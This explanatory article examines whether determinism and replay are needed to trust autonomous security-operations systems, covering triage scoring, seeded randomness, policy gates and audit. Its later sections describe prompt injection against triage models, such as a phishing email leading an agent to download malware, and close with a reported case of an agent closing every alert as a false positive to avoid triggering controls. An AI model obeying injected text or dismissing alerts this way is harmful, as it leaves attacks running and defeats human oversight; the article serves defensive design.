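# Determinism and replay as conditions for trusting autonomous security systems

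## What determinism and replay mean in a security system

An autonomous security system is software that investigates signs of attack on an organisation's computers and decides how to respond, partly or wholly without a person. A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same inputs, including inputs that don't appear on screen, such as stored data, the software version and any random numbers. Some builders of security software treat determinism as a condition of trust because, they argue, it lets anyone run a past decision again and check it. Other builders base their trust on other things, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same input and what a "replay" repeats.

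### From alert to decision

Most of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of alerts from detection tools at tens of thousands a day, nearly all of them harmless. The first stage is triage, in which an analyst gathers the evidence around an alert and either closes it or escalates it for deeper study. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, but if an analyst closes an alert caused by a real attack, it may never get a second look and the attack continues.

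Firewalls block traffic automatically, and security tools have run playbooks for years, as Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the company Dariel, pointed out to IT-Online. Playbooks are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance. Language models add the ability to read evidence from several sources and choose between actions.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small system of this kind. A fixed query first summarises the network logs from around the time of the alert. A language model reads the summary and the alert, selects up to four prepared database queries, may write one more of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. Ordinary code runs these searches within set limits. A second call to the model condenses the results, and a third judges the alert malicious, benign, uncertain or in need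 of further investigation. In the last case, the loop runs once more.

That system stops at the verdict. Others go on to containment, which means limiting an attack, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. According to Slankamenac, a system can take narrow containment steps within seconds when the evidence is clear.

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department runs a program that nobody in the organisation has run before, and the program contacts an internet domain registered a week ago. A sensor raises an alert at 09:14. The system can close the alert, escalate it to a person, or isolate the laptop. It decides using a simple points system, adding 40 points for an unknown program, 30 for a domain less than thirty days old, and another 40 if a threat-intelligence list (a shared list of known malicious files and addresses) includes the domain. It closes the alert below 50 points,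 escalates it from 50 to 99, and isolates the laptop at 100 or more. At 09:14 no list includes the domain, so the score is 70 and the system escalates the alert.

### Four inputs to one decision

The decision can be written as

y = f(x, s, m, r)

where *y* is the decision and *x* is the alert as it arrived. The letter *s* stands for the state that the system looks up while it decides: threat intelligence, the clock, the replies of any tools it calls. *m* is the version of the software and of any model inside it, with all settings, and *r* is the set of random draws. A deterministic system gives the same *y* whenever all four are the same. The slogan "same input, same output" tends to bring only *x* to mind, and for *x* alone it fails quickly.

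Suppose an auditor reruns the laptop decision that evening. By then a threat-intelligence list includes the domain, so the score rises to 110 and the system isolates the laptop. Six weeks later she runs it again with the old list restored, but forgets to reset the clock. The domain now counts as seven weeks old and earns no points, so the score falls to 40 and the system closes the alert. The same alert has now led to all three decisions, with no change to the program.

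Outside state does change this much in practice. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues) tracked how 65 antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal labeled the same 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Over half of the label changes were reversed the next day. Engine updates were the main cause, but about 15% of the changes occurred between scans by an engine whose version number and update date had stayed the same, and the researchers had no good explanation for them. A triage system that asks such a service about the unknown program brings all of this variation into *s*, even if its own code is deterministic.

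A change in the version *m* is harder to notice. If the developer lowers the isolation threshold from 100 points to 70, the system now isolates the laptop when given the original alert, list and clock. If the system uses a learned model, the log has to identify the exact model, and a name may not be enough. Khatchadourian (2026) notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a model's local alias does not uniquely identify its weights, the numbers that training produced. The log can also lose part of *x*. If it keeps the domain but drops the program's fingerprint, the system cannot establish that the program was unknown, and the score drops to 30.

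To see the effect of *r*, suppose the system randomly selects one in twenty of the alerts it would otherwise close and sends them to a person as a spot check. Suppose also that the domain in the laptop alert was a year old, so the alert scored 40 and would have been closed if it hadn't been selected. An auditor who reruns the alert with a fresh draw will see it closed nineteen times out of twenty, and may wrongly conclude that someone interfered. A language model uses a random draw at every step, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and a random number picks one.

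A designer can shorten this list of inputs. AgentTriage (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing security incidents caused by AI agents, computes its diagnosis as D = C(τ, v, π), where τ is the recorded trace of events, v is the version of the adapter that translates those events into a common format, and π is a policy fixed before the agent ran. The computation reads no other state, draws no random numbers and calls no language model, so two people with the same three inputs get the same diagnosis, byte for byte.

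Whether a system repeats itself also depends on whether *y*, the left side of the equation, means the label or the investigation behind it. Two runs on the laptop alert might both end in escalation, one after checking the domain and the other after searching the user's logins. Khatchadourian measured both kinds of repeatability on fifty synthetic data-repair cases, running each three times. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%.

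### Re-execution and playback

"Replay" can mean playback or re-execution. Playback shows the stored record of a past decision: the alert at 09:14, the empty reply from the threat-intelligence list, the 70 points, and the escalation. Re-execution runs the recorded version of the software on the recorded inputs to compute the decision again. Playback works for any system that keeps records, even one that decides at random. It lets an auditor read what happened to the extent that the record is accurate, so some builders add protections that make later tampering visible. Only re-execution can test whether that software, given those inputs, reaches that decision.

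Many systems combine re-execution and playback. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that stores everything an agent does as events in one log. Replaying a run re-executes the surrounding code but plays back the language model's recorded answers instead of calling the model again. For this to work, the code may not read the clock or draw random values directly, and it may reach the outside world only through the framework's own tools. A strict mode compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. Nakajima claims only that a run can be rebuilt from an existing log, and the agent may well act differently in a fresh run.

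For re-executing the model itself, Khatchadourian separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new answers, from a controlled replay, in which the tools' original answers are frozen. In the laptop case, a live rerun tests both whether the system behaves as before and whether the world has changed. Freezing the answers removes the second question, but only while the agent makes the same requests as it did the first time. If it requests the user's login history on the rerun, which it didn't do at 09:14, the record contains no answer, and the experimenter needs a rule for that case.

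### Random or learned, and still repeatable

A system that makes random choices can still be re-executed exactly. Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator that starts from one value, the seed, and derives a long sequence from it by fixed arithmetic, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the SOC picks a secret seed each morning from an unpredictable physical source and stores it, nobody outside can predict which alerts will go to spot checks that day. In the evening, an auditor with the seed can recompute every draw and confirm that the laptop alert was among the one in twenty selected for a spot check. The seed must stay secret until the system has made its last draw from it, because anyone who has the seed can compute the remaining draws.

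*Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, makes the same point about airports that search 5% of passengers at random. Security requires that travellers cannot foresee their selection, but accountability requires only that they can check it afterwards. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a way to do both. The US airport security agency first commits to a secret value, and someone then rolls dice to produce a second one. The selection depends on both values, so the agency cannot steer it. Members of the public can later redo the calculation and compare it with the announced result. Without some such record, even the full source code is not enough to check a result. A post on an LSE blog observes that a reviewer of a computerised lottery could confirm that the software calls for a random pick,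 but not that the right person won.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) presents a framework that estimates the risk of an agent's actions by averaging over many random simulations. The software derives each seed from the action and the state of the system, so the same action in the same state always gets the same random draws. This suits risk estimates but would be a poor way to schedule spot checks, because an attacker who knew the inputs and the method could predict when the checks would happen.

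Learned models can also be deterministic. Training involves chance, but the weights are fixed once it ends, and running the model is arithmetic on those weights. A classifier that scores files as malicious or benign typically uses no randomness when it runs. A language model can also avoid random sampling by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, a setting known as temperature zero. Its output can still vary because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and other requests on the same server.

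In Khatchadourian's records of fifty synthetic compliance alerts, with eight trials each, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same recorded decision in all eight trials of every alert. GPT-OSS 20B did so for 86% of the alerts. Both models ran on a local machine at temperature zero with the same requested seed. A stored seed is therefore useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a replay will produce the same decision. Eight matching trials don't prove determinism either, because a system that gives one label 90% of the time and another label 10% of the time will still give the same label in eight independent trials about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

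### Correctness, explanation and robustness

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable, as the spot checks show. People also tend to credit a deterministic system with other virtues it may lack.

Correctness is the most important of these. Eilertsen and colleagues ran a baseline test in which a model gave its verdict from only the alert and the log summary, without any investigation. Gemma 3 27B, one of the four models they tested, answered "benign" in all 100 runs on logs from a quiet period and in all 100 runs on logs from an attack. Its answers were consistent, but those on the attack logs were wrong. Repeating the test did not reveal the error, though better evidence helped when the researchers gave the model the full workflow. Missing evidence limits even a careful deterministic design. If the program on the laptop copied files to a memory stick and no sensor recorded it, every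 re-execution will omit the theft. Ying and colleagues state this limit for AgentTriage, whose guarantee covers only recorded events. On 120 cases with independently settled answers, its diagnosis was right in every required respect 85.8% of the time, and replaying the remaining cases would reproduce the same errors.

Repeatability also does not explain a verdict. Gemma gave the same answer each time, but its justifications were often empty. Anyone can see how the points rule for the laptop reached 70, but that is because the rule is simple. A large neural network can return the same score every time without showing an analyst why.

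Robustness means that a small, irrelevant change to the input does not alter the decision. Matching a file's fingerprint against a list of known malware is deterministic but not robust. TechTarget reported that someone recompiled a program from the Triton malware, which was linked to a 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia, changing only the compilation time. This gave the file a new fingerprint, and at first only 10 of 68 antivirus vendors flagged it. Determinism guarantees the same decision only when the input is identical, and an attacker can change the input slightly.

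### Three positions

*Deterministic, or It Doesn't Ship* (2026), a journal entry by the developer of the security product Vyrox, takes the strictest of three positions, that an autonomous security system deserves trust only if the same input provably gives the same decision every time. Even then, the developer leaves containment to a person. A middle position lets the model's reasoning vary but uses a deterministic policy gate to permit, refuse or defer each action the model proposes. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for such a gate, therefore limits replay to the authorisation decisions. The third position trusts adaptive judgement on the basis of its measured results, and vendors sell versions of it. Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?* contrasts fixed playbooks with platforms that reason through unfamiliar situations, while SIRP's *The age of the self-driving SOC* promises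 systems that improve the longer they run.

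## The case for requiring determinism before autonomy

An attack is reproducible when someone can replay its exact steps and get exactly the same result. *Deterministic, or It Doesn't Ship*, by the developer of Vyrox, applies this standard to the software that responds to attacks. The core of Vyrox is therefore a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only by transitions its author has listed. Before it reports that a step succeeded, it writes the step to a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected.

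WitFoo, another security vendor arguing for the kind of product it sells, makes a similar case to auditors. In its slides, it ties the auditability of an AI workflow to how much of the workflow is deterministic, and it classes language model output as "commentary, not primary evidence".

### Necessary but not sufficient

The developer of Vyrox leaves containment to a person, because a program might misread a log and quarantine a production database. Determinism would not prevent that mistake, so it is necessary for trust here but not sufficient to let a machine act.

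Vyrox's *Architecture*, the product's engineering reference, requires a person to approve containment for every critical or high-severity alert until the company has a year of data on false positives for each customer. Customers can already opt in to automatic approval for low-severity alerts. The journal entry calls human approval a line the developer will not move, but the reference allows the requirement to end once the error rate has been measured. Defenders of adaptive judgement rest their whole case on this kind of evidence.

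The reference also describes a triage process that is only partly deterministic. Fixed rules first combine the warning signs in an alert into a confidence between 0 and 1 using noisy-OR, which treats each sign as a separate chance that the alert is malicious and computes the chance that at least one is right. At 0.75 or above, the system accepts the rules' verdict. At 0.25 or below, it labels the alert benign, and for values in between it uses a language model.

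Vyrox keeps its weights private, but suppose an unknown program counts for 0.4 and a newly registered domain for 0.3. The laptop alert from 09:14 then scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and a language model decides the verdict. That verdict depends on which of three models handles the alert, because the system switches to a backup when the first is overloaded. It also depends on the customer's daily budget for model calls, because once the budget runs out, the system returns a medium-severity verdict without calling a model. A quick test might miss this variation, because the system stores each verdict for 24 hours and returns the stored one when the same alert comes in again.

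Vyrox estimates that 80% of alerts are obvious enough for the rules to handle. By that estimate, the strict determinism requirement doesn't cover the remaining 20%, the ambiguous alerts an auditor is most likely to ask about. Vyrox says it doesn't use rules alone because they miss anything new. To meet the requirement for every alert, a builder must also make the learned model give the same output whenever it gets the same input. One way is to run the model in 8-bit integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't change the sum, fix the order of any remaining operations, and store a fingerprint of the exact compiled model with each verdict.

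### What an exact rerun is for

If the recipe works, it helps with three jobs, one of which is defending past decisions. Six months after the system closes an alert, an audit committee or a regulator may ask why. The operator of a deterministic system can hand over the input and the model so that the questioner can reproduce the decision. The operator of a system that samples its answers may have to say that the model happened to draw an unlikely word. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun it to check.

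Investigators also need to reconstruct incidents. If an intruder spent a month in the network, they will want to know whether the system missed the early signs or an analyst dismissed its alerts, because the first calls for changes to the software and the second for changes to how people work. Re-executing the system over the stored events can answer this, and playback can answer it more directly if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. Re-execution is useful when the log has gaps, or when investigators want to know what the system would have done with one more piece of evidence.

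The case for requiring determinism is strongest for testing a new version, which has no past decisions to replay. Suppose a team keeps 1,000 old alerts and runs the current version on all of them twice. If an average of 5% of verdicts flip between identical runs, the two runs will differ on about 50 alerts, though anything from about 36 to 64 would be ordinary.

Now the team installs a new version that changes ten verdicts, one of which closes an alert from a real attack. Comparing the old version with the new one gives about 59 differences, which is within the ordinary range. The team can't tell from the count that anything has changed, or from reading all 59 cases which differences the new version caused. With a deterministic system and frozen inputs, the same comparison gives exactly ten differences, and the team can read them all before release.

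The team can recover some of this by running each version five times and taking the majority verdict on each alert. If every alert is equally likely to flip, that leaves, on average, less than one false difference in 1,000 alerts. But the flips may well cluster in borderline cases. If 100 of the alerts come out each way half the time and the other 900 never vary, two runs still differ on about 50, but majority voting doesn't help because the majority verdict on each of those 100 is equally likely to go either way.

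Running each alert five times helps expose the unstable ones, because an alert with evenly split outcomes gives the same result all five times only once in sixteen. The team can then rely on differences between versions on the stable alerts, but it has to compare frequencies on the rest, which takes many runs. If the new version closes a borderline alert 60% of the time instead of 50%, the team needs nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A variable system can therefore be tested, but testing it takes many times more runs, and some small changes will go undetected.

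### Procedural regularity

The demand for reproducible decisions also comes from legal theory. The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) asks how the public can hold computer systems to account when they choose whom to audit, search or admit to a country. Its baseline is procedural regularity, which means that the authority applies announced rules consistently in every case. The article traces this idea to due process in US constitutional law, which requires rules to be general and not made for one person.

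For a computer system, they turn this into four requirements:

- The same policy produces every decision.
- The authority fixes and records the policy before it knows whose cases will come up.
- A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the policy and its inputs.
- No interested party controls any random input.

They add that a perfectly regular procedure may still apply a bad policy.

Random choice is compatible with these requirements, but Kroll and colleagues show how easily it defeats accountability. Suppose an official settles cases with a biased coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. He can announce tails whenever he wants that result, and nobody can prove him wrong, because the coin does sometimes land tails. With a computer, he can rerun the program until it gives the answer he likes, or reorder the cases so that the people he prefers get the favourable draws. In a similar case,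 an employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association was sentenced to prison after installing software on the machine that made the draws and buying winning tickets.

The article's remedy is a recorded seed that the authority cannot choose alone, as in the airport scheme with the dice. The applicant can supply the second value by entering a number on the application form.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) uses procedural regularity to compare types of automated decision system. Of the six kinds of evidence that Solozobov thinks a decision record should hold, rule engines supply five by construction, while systems of AI agents supply none in full. The comparison applies Solozobov's own framework and includes no measurements of running systems.

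The principle only partly applies to a SOC. It protects people who are subject to a decision, and an attacker has no claim to equal treatment. An employee whose laptop the system isolates may well have such a claim, particularly if she suspects that someone singled her out. The rule that policy comes before cases is also hard to apply to systems that learn as they go. Kroll and colleagues point out that when a model updates itself after each decision, a reviewer needs to know exactly when the system processed each case, in addition to having the code and the data.

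### The argument step by step

These reasons support a three-step argument. Trusting an autonomous system requires checking its decisions, checking them requires re-execution, and re-execution is informative only if the system is deterministic. If all three steps hold, nobody should trust an autonomous system that isn't deterministic.

Trusting an autonomous security system requires checking it, and its record of past results is a weak check. If the system wrongly closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, the error goes into the record as a success. Solozobov describes the same difficulty for automated decisions in general, where people may learn whether a decision was right only months later, or never. So there is good reason to check how the system reached a decision as well as how the decision turned out.

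An analyst can judge from the stored evidence about the laptop whether escalation was right, without running anything, so the claim that checking requires re-execution is too strong. Re-execution tests only whether this software, given these inputs, gives this verdict. It wouldn't show whether escalation was right. Solozobov observes that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to evaluate it, for instance because they don't show whether the right data was available or whether the model suited the task.

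A checker can answer even that question without running the model again. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from the company Genupixel about AI agents that use tools, describes two ways to do so. Trusted hardware is a protected area of a processor that can certify which program ran inside it. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular program turned a particular input into the recorded output, and the checker can verify it without seeing the program or the data.

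Trusted hardware and practical proof systems are both hard to come by for language models. Zhou writes that most providers who sell online access to models don't offer trusted hardware. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a proof system that takes about 44 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou cites about two minutes per interaction for a different system. Estimates therefore vary enormously, but even two minutes is long for a SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day.

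Zhou argues that without these tools, nobody can verify behaviour that they cannot reproduce. If an independent party can't regenerate an agent's output "even approximately", no later check can tell authorised behaviour from unauthorised behaviour. Zhou therefore proposes that an agent that commits to no level of reproducibility should drop one tier in the permissions it can hold. This position resembles the strict one but is weaker, because "approximately" allows a rerun to be informative even when its output differs from the original, which the last step of the strict argument denies.

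### Checking without exact repetition

Karvonen and colleagues show how approximate reproduction can work. The company running the model shares a random seed with a checker. The checker feeds the recorded output through a trusted copy of the model and computes which token that copy would have picked at each position with the same random draw. Rounding differences occasionally change the pick, but more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three candidates for the token.

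The checker scores each mismatch by how far the recorded token fell behind her own choice, averages the scores over many tokens, and raises the alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce in trial runs. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. This kind of check therefore doesn't require exact repetition, but it still depends on the shared seed and on a process that is already close to deterministic.

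Some other tests need no shared seed. They compare a sample of the provider's outputs with outputs from a trusted copy to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. These tests don't require determinism, since even a system that chooses at random can pass or fail, but they check the system as a whole and reveal little about any single decision. Suppose an untampered model would escalate the laptop alert 97 times in 100 and close it 3 times, and the log shows that it closed the alert. A thousand reruns will confirm that closing was possible, but they can't establish whether the model produced that answer or someone inserted it afterwards, which is the same problem as with the official and his coin.

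Zhou offers a statistical guarantee for approximate replay. The checker reruns *n* randomly chosen prompts and passes each one if the new text is similar enough to the old. A system that would fail on a share *p* of all prompts passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If every test passes, *p* is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) with 99% confidence. This upper bound is 4.5% for 100 tests and 2.3% for 200.

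These figures are useful to a company checking that its provider hasn't swapped the model, but less reassuring against an intruder. In a SOC that handles 10,000 alerts a day, 4.5% is 450 alerts, and the intruder may need the system to close only one. The bound also depends on the tests resembling the alerts that matter, but someone who has tampered with a model can choose a rare input to trigger the tampering. Zhou accepts that an adversary can always misbehave on outputs that nobody checks.

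For prose, the similarity test could often pass a substitute model. Zhou sets the pass mark at a character match of 0.10, but outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average. To address this, Zhou combines four similarity measures and flags a prompt when any of them falls too low.

The strict position is therefore right only in a narrow case. A checker who has neither trusted hardware nor a proof needs exact or nearly exact reproduction to settle whether the declared system produced a particular disputed verdict. She doesn't need it to answer questions about how a system behaves overall.

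### The inconsistent analyst

SOCs already trust people who would fail the determinism test. Two analysts may well judge the same alert differently, and one analyst may judge it differently at the end of a long shift. Researchers even judge software against analysts' verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, scored three triage models against analysts' verdicts on 74,909 alerts. They also advise checking whether the categories that a SOC's tools assign to alerts vary with the analyst's identity or shift, in case past verdicts have shaped them. Organisations let analysts close alerts even though nobody can rerun an analyst's decision, so it seems odd to hold software to a stricter standard.

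A defender of the strict rule can reply that organisations have other ways to hold an analyst accountable, since a manager can ask her why she closed an alert, retrain her, or take her off the queue. Kroll and colleagues note that tools developed to oversee human decision-makers often fail when applied to computers, and give the example of judging a program's intent. Reproducing a program's decision would then take the place of questioning it. The defender can add that a program with a bad habit misjudges alerts wherever it runs, while an analyst with the same habit misjudges only those on her own shift. Determinism does not prevent this, however, and makes the error more uniform.

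This reply justifies holding software to a requirement that people don't have to meet. It doesn't establish that the requirement must be determinism, because much of what keeps analysts in check also works on software. A SOC can get a second opinion on a verdict, spot-check closed alerts, or limit what the system may do without permission. Vyrox does the last of these by leaving containment, the most consequential decision in the product, to a person whose judgement nobody can rerun.

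## The case for a deterministic check around a learned model

Vyrox relies on a person to approve containment, while other designers use a policy gate. With a gate, only the step from the model's proposal to an action has to be repeatable. An auditor can then re-execute every decision to act, even if nobody can reproduce the investigation that led to the proposal.

### Why constrain the actions

The main security argument for this design comes from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read. SOCs are an easy target because attackers write many of the emails, file names and commands that a triage model examines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

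David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why better filtering is unlikely to solve prompt injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and wants designers to rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system".

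He wants determinism for a different reason than Vyrox does. He doesn't mention replay, and values a fixed rule because nobody can persuade it with an email. He also likes the principle that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, this would prevent a triage model from doing anything, because it reads attackers' text all day. A policy gate is a milder version, in which the model may propose an action, but software that takes no instructions from the attacker's text decides whether to allow it.

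Other official guidance recommends limits that a gate could enforce. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful adoption* with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations using AI agents for cyber security to give the agents only the permissions they need and to start with lower-risk uses. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells designers to build safeguards into an agent's decision logic so that it cannot bypass approvals. An organisation could do all of this with ordinary access controls and an approval queue, so the recommendations support limiting a model's actions more than they support replay.

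### From proposal to action

*Faramesh*, a preprint by the developer of a gate with that name, describes the process in detail. The gate first converts the model's proposal, which may be an English sentence or a request in one of several technical formats, into a standard record. The record has fixed fields for the actor, the operation, the system and resource affected, the parameters, and how far the effects could spread. In one example, a sentence asking to deploy a payments service and two differently worded software requests all become the same record. The gate discards the model's reasons for the proposal.

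A program that checks the raw text of a request still gives the same answer for the same text, so the preprint's lemma that authorisation cannot be deterministic without this conversion is too strong. However, the program may give different answers to different wordings of the same request. For example, a request to "release" a service might get past a rule written for "deploy". This matters for security because models reword their requests from run to run, and attackers can search for a wording that the rule misses.

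The conversion requires someone to decide in advance which words mean the same thing, and any mistake in that list becomes a mistake in the gate. Ordinary code also struggles to turn an arbitrary English sentence into fixed fields, and using a language model to do it would bring back the variation. The simplest solution is to make the model fill in a form instead of writing free text.

The gate then passes the action to a pure function, along with a policy and a record of the current state. A pure function reads nothing except its inputs and changes nothing outside itself:

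d = B(A, P, S)

Here *A* is the action in standard form, *P* is the policy, *S* is the state, and *d* is the decision to permit, refuse or defer. *Faramesh* requires *d* to be identical whenever *A*, *P* and *S* are identical. Outside facts, such as the number of recent actions or a manager's approval, must be in *S* before the function runs, because a lookup during evaluation might return a different result on a rerun.

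If the function permits the action, the gate issues a signed permission for that exact action, and the tools that carry out actions reject any request without one. A refusal is final, while a deferred action is suspended until the policy or the state changes. If the gate crashes or lacks an input it needs, it refuses. It logs each decision in a hash chain, with the policy version and fingerprints of the action and the state. The operator also has to keep the originals, because a fingerprint can confirm that a stored copy is genuine but can't recreate it.

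In the developer's tests on a single workstation, the process took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. The tests also checked whether the model could bypass the gate, which would make it useless, and none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. However, *Faramesh* also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid permission. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts led to an unauthorised action. The preprint attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. Either some of those led to unauthorised actions, or the figure doesn't measure what the definition describes.

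### The laptop at the gate

Suppose the SOC now lets a language model investigate the laptop alert from 09:14. The model finds that the unknown program has read the browser's saved passwords, and it proposes isolating the laptop. The gate's policy has four rules, and the gate applies the first one that fits:

1. Refuse if the computer isn't in the asset inventory (the organisation's list of its equipment) or if any fact needed below is missing.
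2. Permit if an analyst has approved this exact action in the past 15 minutes.
3. Permit if the inventory lists the computer as a staff laptop and the system has isolated fewer than three computers in the past hour.
4. Defer everything else to an analyst.

The gate permits the isolation if the system has isolated nothing in the past hour. On another morning, the system has already isolated three computers by 09:14, and the gate defers the same proposal because a fourth isolation within the hour could mean either that an attack is spreading or that the model has gone wrong.

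An analyst reviews the evidence and approves the isolation at 09:20. Under the scheme in *Faramesh*, her approval becomes part of the state instead of triggering the isolation directly. The gate then evaluates the proposal again and permits it. If a colleague had removed the laptop from the inventory at 09:18, the gate would have blocked the isolation despite her approval. Every isolation therefore goes through the same function, and an auditor can rerun both evaluations.

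To re-run the check, she needs the proposal, the policy and four facts: the time, the inventory entry, the number of recent isolations and any approval. To re-run the model's investigation, she would need the exact model, the reply to every query it made, and a way to make the model repeat its output. The check is easier to re-run, which is a large part of the middle position's appeal.

The SOC can also test a new policy on old proposals without running the model again. Suppose it wants to lower the limit so that the gate permits an isolation only if there have been fewer than two in the past hour. It can apply the new rule to every stored proposal and review each decision that changes. It must be careful with the stored states, though, because they include the effects of the old policy.

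Suppose the system isolated computers at 09:00, 09:10, 09:20 and 10:05. Under the new limit, the gate would have deferred the 09:20 isolation. But the stored state for 10:05 still counts the isolations at 09:10 and 09:20, so the rerun defers the 10:05 isolation as well. If no analyst had approved the deferred 09:20 isolation, the true count at 10:05 would have been one, and the gate would have permitted the action. The rerun therefore has to recalculate the counts as it goes instead of using the stored ones.

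### A test on simulated cloud operations

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, tested their own prototype of a gate on simulated cloud operations, such as shutting down servers. The model receives a description of the system in which labels such as "Node-A7x" replace real names and addresses. It fills in a form with an action, a target, parameters and a reason. The gate matches the label to the real server, checks the action against a written policy, and then compares the reason with current measurements. If the model proposes shutting down a server because of high processor load but the measured load is 15%, the gate blocks the action.

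The test used 7,500 routine proposals and 2,500 unsafe ones, which the researchers produced by attacking a simulated model. The policy blocked 2,325 of the unsafe proposals, and the comparison with measurements blocked the other 175. The gate added a median delay of about 12.4 milliseconds, more than half of it from evaluating the policy. He and Yu cite a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system. Both delays are negligible compared with an investigation that takes a minute or more.

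The perfect blocking rate depends on the choice of cases. An unsafe proposal that broke no rule and gave an accurate reason would have passed both checks. None of the 2,500 proposals passed, so the test included no such case. A model that misjudges an alert but accurately reports its reason could easily produce one.

To test replay, He and Yu ran a script over the log to reconstruct the routine actions, all of which the system had carried out. All 7,500 reconstructions matched. The script started from the recorded proposals and never ran the model, so it reconstructed only the gate's logic. The match would have been just as good if the model had chosen its proposals at random. The result shows that the log kept enough information to recompute the gate's decisions on permitted actions. The test didn't cover refusals, which may interest an auditor just as much.

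### Facts the model supplies

The rules for the laptop rely on the inventory and on the gate's own records, which a misled model can't alter. But the model still chooses the target, so if it confuses two laptops, the gate checks the wrong one against the rules and permits its isolation.

He and Yu's comparison of reasons with measurements is a partial answer. If the gate requires the model to cite the alert behind each proposal, ordinary code can detect that the alert refers to a different laptop. *Faramesh* rules out this kind of check because it discards the model's reasons as too unreliable to affect authorisation. He and Yu avoid most of the danger of unreliable reasons by requiring every action to pass both the policy check and the comparison with measurements. Their design seems better on this point, because a false reason can at worst get an action past the second check and can't authorise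 anything the policy forbids.

However, this comparison works only when the model's stated reason can be checked against a measurement, such as processor load. There is no such measurement for a claim that a program "behaves like malware", which is the judgement the SOC wanted the model for. An intruder who controls a computer may also be able to falsify the measurements it reports.

### Actions that follow the rules

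A permitted action can still be a mistake. Suppose the unknown program on the accounts laptop is new payroll software, and the system isolates the laptop an hour before the payroll deadline. Every replay will confirm that the gate followed its policy. *Faramesh* lists preventing "hallucinated intent" among the things it doesn't attempt, so the gate can still permit a response to an attack that the model hallucinated.

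Defenders of the gate reply that it limits the damage. Under the example policy, a model that has gone badly wrong can isolate only three laptops an hour without an analyst's approval, and it can't act on a server without approval. The SOC can also correct the policy, for instance by deferring all isolations in the accounts department on payroll days, and rerun old proposals to see what else would change. Correcting a model is harder, because a new instruction may alter its behaviour on unrelated alerts.

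The reply doesn't fully answer an employee who suspects that someone singled her out. The log can show that the gate applied the same rules to every proposal, but the model decided whose laptops to propose. If the model treats her logins as more suspicious than her colleagues', the gate's record will still look regular.

Refusing an action can also be unsafe. If the gate crashes, blocking a refund or a database deletion is cautious, but blocking containment leaves the intruder connected. An attacker who can disable the gate, or the inventory it depends on, therefore gains time. The SOC can reduce this risk by sending failed evaluations straight to an analyst or by falling back on a playbook that isolates laptops under fixed conditions.

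Deferring works only if the analyst considers the request. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* reports, from data published by Anthropic, that users of Anthropic's coding tool approved 93% of permission requests. That could partly be because most requests were reasonable, but Elastic says Anthropic concluded that the oversight was getting worse and redesigned the approval process. Elastic suggests measuring how long approvals take. If an analyst approves every request in three seconds, however complicated, she probably isn't exercising judgement. A gate that defers too often may well produce this habit, so its authors have to keep deferrals rare enough for analysts to take them seriously.

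### Closing an alert is also an action

The gate in the laptop example runs only when the model proposes isolating a computer. If the model classifies an alert about a real attack as harmless, no proposal reaches the gate and the attack continues. In the extreme case Elastic describes, an agent calls every alert a false positive and never triggers a control, because its role permits it to close alerts.

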